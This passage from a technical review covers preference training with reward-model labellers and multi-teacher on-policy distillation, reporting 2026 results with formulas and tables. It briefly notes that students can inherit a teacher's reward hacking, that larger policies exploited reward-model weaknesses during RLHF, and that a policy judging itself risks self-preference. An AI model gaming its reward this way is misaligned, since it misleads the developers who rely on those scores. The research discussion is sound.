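Adding new responses labelled by the implicit labeller improved ordinary DPO by 3.5 points. Replacing that labeller with a separate reward model added another 5.9 points. Without any new responses, the reward model's softened labels added 4.7 points. The new responses and the reward model therefore both help, and a sizeable share of the apparent benefit of fresh data comes from the labeller. DP3O also took 42% less time than three rounds of iterative DPO (1.55 hours against 2.67).

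The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of freshness. Each new pair contained the best and worst of eight responses, while each original pair came from only two, so the new pairs probably had a larger quality gap. The scores from individual rounds can also be misleading. Iterative DPO scored 41.2, 61.8 and 72.7 after its three rounds, and was behind ordinary DPO until the last one because each round used only a third of the prompts.

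A further experiment suggests why the separate reward model was the better labeller. Zhang, Zhou and Cai randomised the labels of the training pairs. DPO memorised these labels almost perfectly, while the reward model, built on the same language model, stayed close to chance accuracy. A reward model outputs one number per response, but DPO can adjust the probability of every token, which gives it many more ways to fit mistakes in the data.

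A separate labeller helps only while it is reasonably accurate. When the researchers flipped 45% of the original labels, ordinary DPO's win rate fell to 37.6, while iterative DPO's win rates were 19.3, 12.8 and 11.3 in successive rounds. The reward model had learned very little about quality from those labels, and each round trained the policy on more of its mistakes. New human comparisons, as in Apple's process, let a developer correct the reward model before the next round.

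## Specialist teachers that score every token

Judges and reward models usually assess whole responses. A student model can instead learn from the probability that a stronger model assigns to each token the student writes, which requires no comparisons between responses. In 2026, many developers used this method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), to combine specialist models in fields such as mathematics and software engineering into one general model.

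### How a teacher scores a response

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, start from one model that has had ordinary supervised training. Copies of it become specialists through reinforcement learning, each with rewards suited to its field. Another copy becomes the student, and its training repeats four steps:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The prompt's domain label selects a teacher.
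3. The teacher reads the response and computes, at each position, how likely it would have been to write the student's token after the same preceding text.
4. Training raises the student's probability for tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does, and lowers it for tokens that the teacher finds less likely.

The objective is to minimise the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher at every position:

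$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{T(x)}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\Big]$$

Here $T(x)$ is the teacher for the prompt's domain and $y_{<t}$ is the response up to token $t$. This is the KL penalty from RLHF with the teacher in place of the reference model and no reward. "Reverse" means that the student's probabilities, not the teacher's, weight the comparison. In the simplest version, the signal for each token is

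$$A_t = \log \pi_{T(x)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student answers "What is 7 × 8?" with "7 × 8 is 54. Check:" and then continues. The table gives invented probabilities for three of the answer's tokens.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 54 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| Check | 0.10 | 0.40 | +1.39 |

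Training doesn't change the probability of "is", but it makes "54" much less likely and "Check" more likely. The teacher scores "Check" highly because it comes just after a mistake. The teacher's own solutions would rarely contain that mistake, so a student that only imitated them would see few examples of how to recover from it.

A single token gives a noisy estimate of the divergence. If the student gives "54" and "56" a probability of 50% each and the teacher gives them 2% and 98%, the signal is −3.22 when the student writes "54" and +0.67 when it writes "56". The average, −1.27, is the negative of the divergence. To avoid this noise, DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Comparing only the most likely tokens takes less computation. This worked better than using single tokens in the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026)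 but slightly worse in Ma and colleagues' tests.

The size of the signal may matter less than its sign. In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) replaced each token's signal with its sign, +1 or −1. A 4-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 65.1 on six mathematics tests, compared with 64.1 with the full signal. The average was 64.5 when they used only the tokens to which the teacher gave at least 2.2 times the probability the student did, which were fewer than 1.5% of the total.

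### What changes compared with preference pairs

A preference pair provides one label for two whole responses. If each response has 500 tokens, the label doesn't show which of the 1,000 tokens made the difference. A specialist teacher scores every token, so it provides 500 signals for one such response. The developer needs prompts with domain labels, but no judge or stored responses. The process never marks one response as better than another, so it replaces preference data rather than generating it.

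The signals show what the teacher would write, which is not always good. When the student starts from the same checkpoint as the teacher, the signals for a response initially add up to the log ratio between the teacher and that checkpoint, which DPO treats as an implicit reward. The student therefore learns whatever the teacher's training reinforced, including any reward hacking.

The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities. A proprietary model that returns only text can write responses for a pool or be part of a panel, but it can't score tokens. The teacher and student usually need the same vocabulary as well, because their probabilities don't line up if one splits a word into two tokens and the other into three. In *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) tried converting the scores of a teacher with a different vocabulary. Adding this teacher raised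 the student's average mathematics score by 3.3 points, though the comparison had no matched control.

### Which developers use it

Xiaomi introduced the multi-teacher version in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Ma and colleagues report that the student matched or beat its specialist teachers on five of seven benchmarks and fell at most 2.2 points short on the other two. DeepSeek had previously trained one model with reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, but for DeepSeek-V4 it replaced that stage entirely with distillation from more than ten teachers.

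Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes two rounds of distillation and 11 specialists, whose areas range from software engineering to resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents. Some second-round teachers started from the student that the first round produced. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two stages for Super, because some skills peaked within a few steps and then declined while others improved slowly. The smaller Lightning model skipped distillation.

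The method has also spread to smaller models. OvisOCR3, a 0.8-billion-parameter model that reads text in documents, learned from five teachers with 4 billion parameters each. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes an engineering model with four teachers. *MOPD-Router* (2026) also lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models trained this way, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds KAT-Coder-V2.

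### How much of the specialists' skill survives

MOPD is widely used, but controlled tests have given conflicting results on whether it beats the alternatives. Ma and colleagues combined three specialists (mathematics, instruction following and software engineering) into a 30-billion-parameter model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus-MOPD*, combined five into a 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of the specialists' improvement that the combined model kept.

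| Method | Ma and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 94% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 88% | 87% |
| Merging the specialists' parameters, best recipe | 86% | – |
| Imitating the specialists' responses | 82% | – |
| Distilling each specialist into its own student | – | 93% |

The method in the last row produces five separate models, and its results suggest that most of MOPD's loss in Yu and colleagues' test came from combining domains, not from distillation itself. MOPD may still be worth using for its efficiency. In Ma and colleagues' runs, it roughly matched the teachers with 25,000 to 30,000 samples each for instruction following and software engineering, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain to come close.

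### Choosing the teacher

Most developers choose a teacher by the prompt's domain label. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the specialist in a subject is the best guide to every question in it, using specialists in chemistry, materials science and physics, all based on Qwen3-8B. On multiple-choice training questions, the teacher matched to the subject was right 52.9% of the time, while at least one of the three was right 65.7% of the time. Some of this 12.8-point difference is probably luck, since three teachers have more chances than one to guess correctly. The chemistry specialist also scored higher than the physics specialist on physics.

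In this method, a teacher comments on the student's wrong responses to a question only if a program has confirmed that the teacher's own answer is right. A slowly updated copy of the student receives the comments, along with a correct response from the student if there is one, and the copy's token probabilities become the training signal.

With Qwen3-8B as the student, average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 67.1%, compared with 64.2% when the teacher was chosen by domain label. Using all three teachers without checking their answers made the student worse. But the full method improved the average for only two of five students and lowered it by 2.6 to 4.0 points for the others. It also needs questions with known answers, and on 34.3% of the training questions no teacher was right.

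Lin and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't need known answers. Every teacher scores every token, and if all the scores point in the same direction, the student follows it. When the directions differ, the student follows the prompt's own specialist, unless that would conflict strongly with the other teachers, in which case the token gets no training signal. In their experiments, this beat using domain labels on mathematics and code, but it requires every teacher to process every response.

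Simpler ways of combining teachers have worked less well. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) averaged the teachers' probabilities, which changed the student's overall score by between −0.7 and +0.3 points. When Yu and colleagues tested the token-by-token weighting from *MOPD-Router*, the student kept only 53% of the specialists' gains.

### When one teacher drowns out the others

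Even with the right teacher for each prompt, one domain can dominate the student's training. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 students of three sizes with specialist teachers in mathematics, code and instruction following. In the first batch, the instruction-following signals were 2.3 to 4.4 times as spread out as the signals from all domains together, while the mathematics signals were about half as spread out. Instruction-following responses are short and supplied about 1% of the tokens, but they accounted for 94% of the initial gradient for the 4-billion-parameter student.

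To correct this, the researchers multiply each domain's signals by

$$w_d = \frac{\sigma_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_d}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the signals in domain $d$ and $\sigma_{\text{all}}$ is that of all signals together. They keep the multiplier between 0.25 and 4. If $\sigma_{\text{all}}$ is 1, mathematics signals with a standard deviation of 0.5 count double, and instruction-following signals with a standard deviation of 5 count a quarter as much (the formula gives 0.2, but the limit raises it to 0.25).

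| Average of six benchmarks | 9B student | 4B student | 2B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 57.1 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Best single teacher | 58.5 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
| MOPD | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| MOPD with rescaled signals | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Imitating the teachers' responses | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |

Without rescaling, three teachers were no better than the best one alone, and the students gained nothing in mathematics. Rescaling helped students of every size, mainly by reducing the influence of the instruction-following teacher. Fixed weights of 2, 1 and 0.25 for mathematics, code and instruction following worked about as well for the two larger students, so a developer may not need to recalculate the weights for each batch.

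In the last row, imitating stored responses from the same teachers, much as in Apple's committee distillation, beat both versions of MOPD by at least three points. This raises doubts about the whole approach and contradicts Ma and colleagues' finding that imitation keeps less of the specialists' skill. However, the methods used different amounts of training text and compute, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

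### Stronger teachers that make the student worse

Ma and colleagues also replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model. The student scored 54.5 on AIME 2026 before distillation and 65.3 after distillation from the original specialist, but only 51.6 with the larger model. When training compared the 64 most likely tokens instead of single tokens, the score fell to 0.4. The larger model's initial divergence from the student was about five times the original specialist's (0.19 against 0.04). It assigned low probability to much of the student's reasoning, so most signals discouraged what the student had written and few indicated what to write instead.

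Benchmark scores are a poor way to choose a teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter student that reinforcement learning had improved. Distilling the student's earlier version back into it erased those gains, as expected. Distilling from a 7-billion-parameter teacher in the same family as the earlier version lowered the student to almost the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student. In their experiments, a useful teacher had to reason similarly to the student and know something the student's training had not covered.

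One remedy is to first train the student briefly on the teacher's written responses. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that this rescued failing runs. Nvidia added the same step for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* after finding that teachers from very different training pipelines did not combine well.

Xu and colleagues instead transfer only what each teacher learned in its specialist training. For teachers $T_i$ that started from models $B_i$, their target is

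$$\pi_{\text{target}}(v) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\prod_i \frac{\pi_{T_i}(v)}{\pi_{B_i}(v)}$$

where $v$ is a possible next token and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the student before distillation. If a mathematics teacher and the model it started from both begin a sentence with "Wait" 30% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the student keeps its own habit. When three teachers scored each response together, this raised the mathematics average from 29.4 to 33.5. When each prompt had one teacher and training mixed the domains, it made little difference.

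The safest teachers are therefore specialists trained from the same starting checkpoint as the student, which limits how varied they can be. They probably share many of the student's errors, and distillation can't correct a mistake that the relevant teacher also makes.

### Where preference data is still needed

Specialist teachers for mathematics and code need no preference data, because a program can check the answer or run the code. Conversation can't be checked this way, so Nvidia trained the alignment teacher for Nemotron 3.5 Super mainly with RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. A reward model compared each of the teacher's responses with one from Gemma 4 31B. The teacher then received 20% of the student's prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second. Human preferences therefore reach the student through the teacher's token probabilities.

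Problems with reward models also arise when training the teacher. Nvidia observed that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model during RLHF, so it built a larger reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat teacher.

For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model for DeepSeek-V4 with one that writes an assessment based on set criteria, and it reports needing only a few human annotations. The policy itself serves as this reward model, which creates a risk of self-preference.

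Preference data also matters for prompts that no specialist covers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* assigns these prompts to a frozen copy of the student from before distillation. The copy gives no signal while the student matches it and pulls the student back if it drifts, so it can only preserve existing skills. To improve the student's tone or its handling of a sensitive subject, a developer would first have to train a specialist, which requires someone to decide which responses are better.
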